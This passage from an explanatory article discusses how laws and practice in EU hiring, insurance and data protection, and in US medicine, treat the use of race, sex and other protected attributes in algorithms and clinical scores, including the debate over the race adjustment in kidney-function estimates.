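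*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a method rewards applicants for choosing fields that women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those who choose machine learning.

If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible model can reconstruct it and apply a separate rule to each group anyway. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be just as legally suspect as one that uses the group directly.

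Their theorem assumes that the true probabilities are known, so it doesn't show that separate thresholds work well for small groups. It also concerns equal selection rates, whereas demographic experts aim at accuracy. But the problem with proxies still applies, because a network that learns from group labels and routes by appearance can send a woman to the men's expert if she resembles the men in its training data. Lipton and colleagues find that using separate thresholds openly is more accurate, but in US hiring, section 703(l) forbids this for employment tests.

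### European law

EU data-protection law gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, among others. Age and sex are not on that list, but EU directives also limit their use. For example, insurers have had to offer men and women the same prices on new contracts since December 2012.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, to the AI Act. The article lets developers and users of AI systems process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not share the protected data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes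 first.

These conditions suit a one-off audit, or the training of a model that doesn't need the attribute afterwards. A race-specific expert requires the race of every new person it is used on, so Article 4a is unlikely to be a sufficient legal basis. The operator would need another one, such as explicit consent.

The same regulation moved the deadlines for many high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A separate reform of data law is still under negotiation. In October, member states agreed on a position that would make more personal data available for AI training, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

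### Medicine and the dispute over race

Doctors may use group attributes much more freely. Joren and colleagues cite the Denver HIV Risk Score, which uses age, gender, race and sexual practices, and a stroke-risk score that includes sex. EU data-protection law has a separate exception for diagnosis and treatment. In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 rule under that section required providers to look for decision tools that use attributes such as race and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but did not ban those inputs outright.

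The main reason for the difference is that patients usually benefit from an accurate prediction, whatever it is, while a job or loan applicant benefits from a favourable one. This reasoning is weaker when patients compete for treatment, as they do for donor organs.

Race is the most disputed attribute, and the best-known case is the estimation of kidney function. A formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. This raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, which was too high for the patient to build up time on the US transplant waiting list, where the limit is 20. In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended a new formula without race.

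Opponents of race adjustments argue that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, that one multiplier cannot fit everyone described as Black, and that the adjustment delayed care for patients who needed it. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' kidney-injury study, adding sex and race to the model raised the error rate for Black men, which supports part of this argument.

Defenders of the race adjustment reply that leaving race out doesn't remove the difference between groups. The 2021 formula tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others, which is the usual compromise when one model is fitted to all groups. An estimate that is too low can also do harm. For example, a patient with an unadjusted estimate of 27 falls below the limit of 30 for the diabetes drug metformin, but the old adjustment would have raised the estimate to 31.

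Both sides can be right about different patients, so the argument depends partly on which errors do more harm. A better measurement can make the choice less important. For kidneys, adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, gives more accurate estimates without using race. Benner and colleagues similarly prefer changing the oximeter's sensor to correcting its readings by race. Where no such measurement exists, Joren and colleagues advise caution about using race in clinical scores and suggest letting patients decline to report it.
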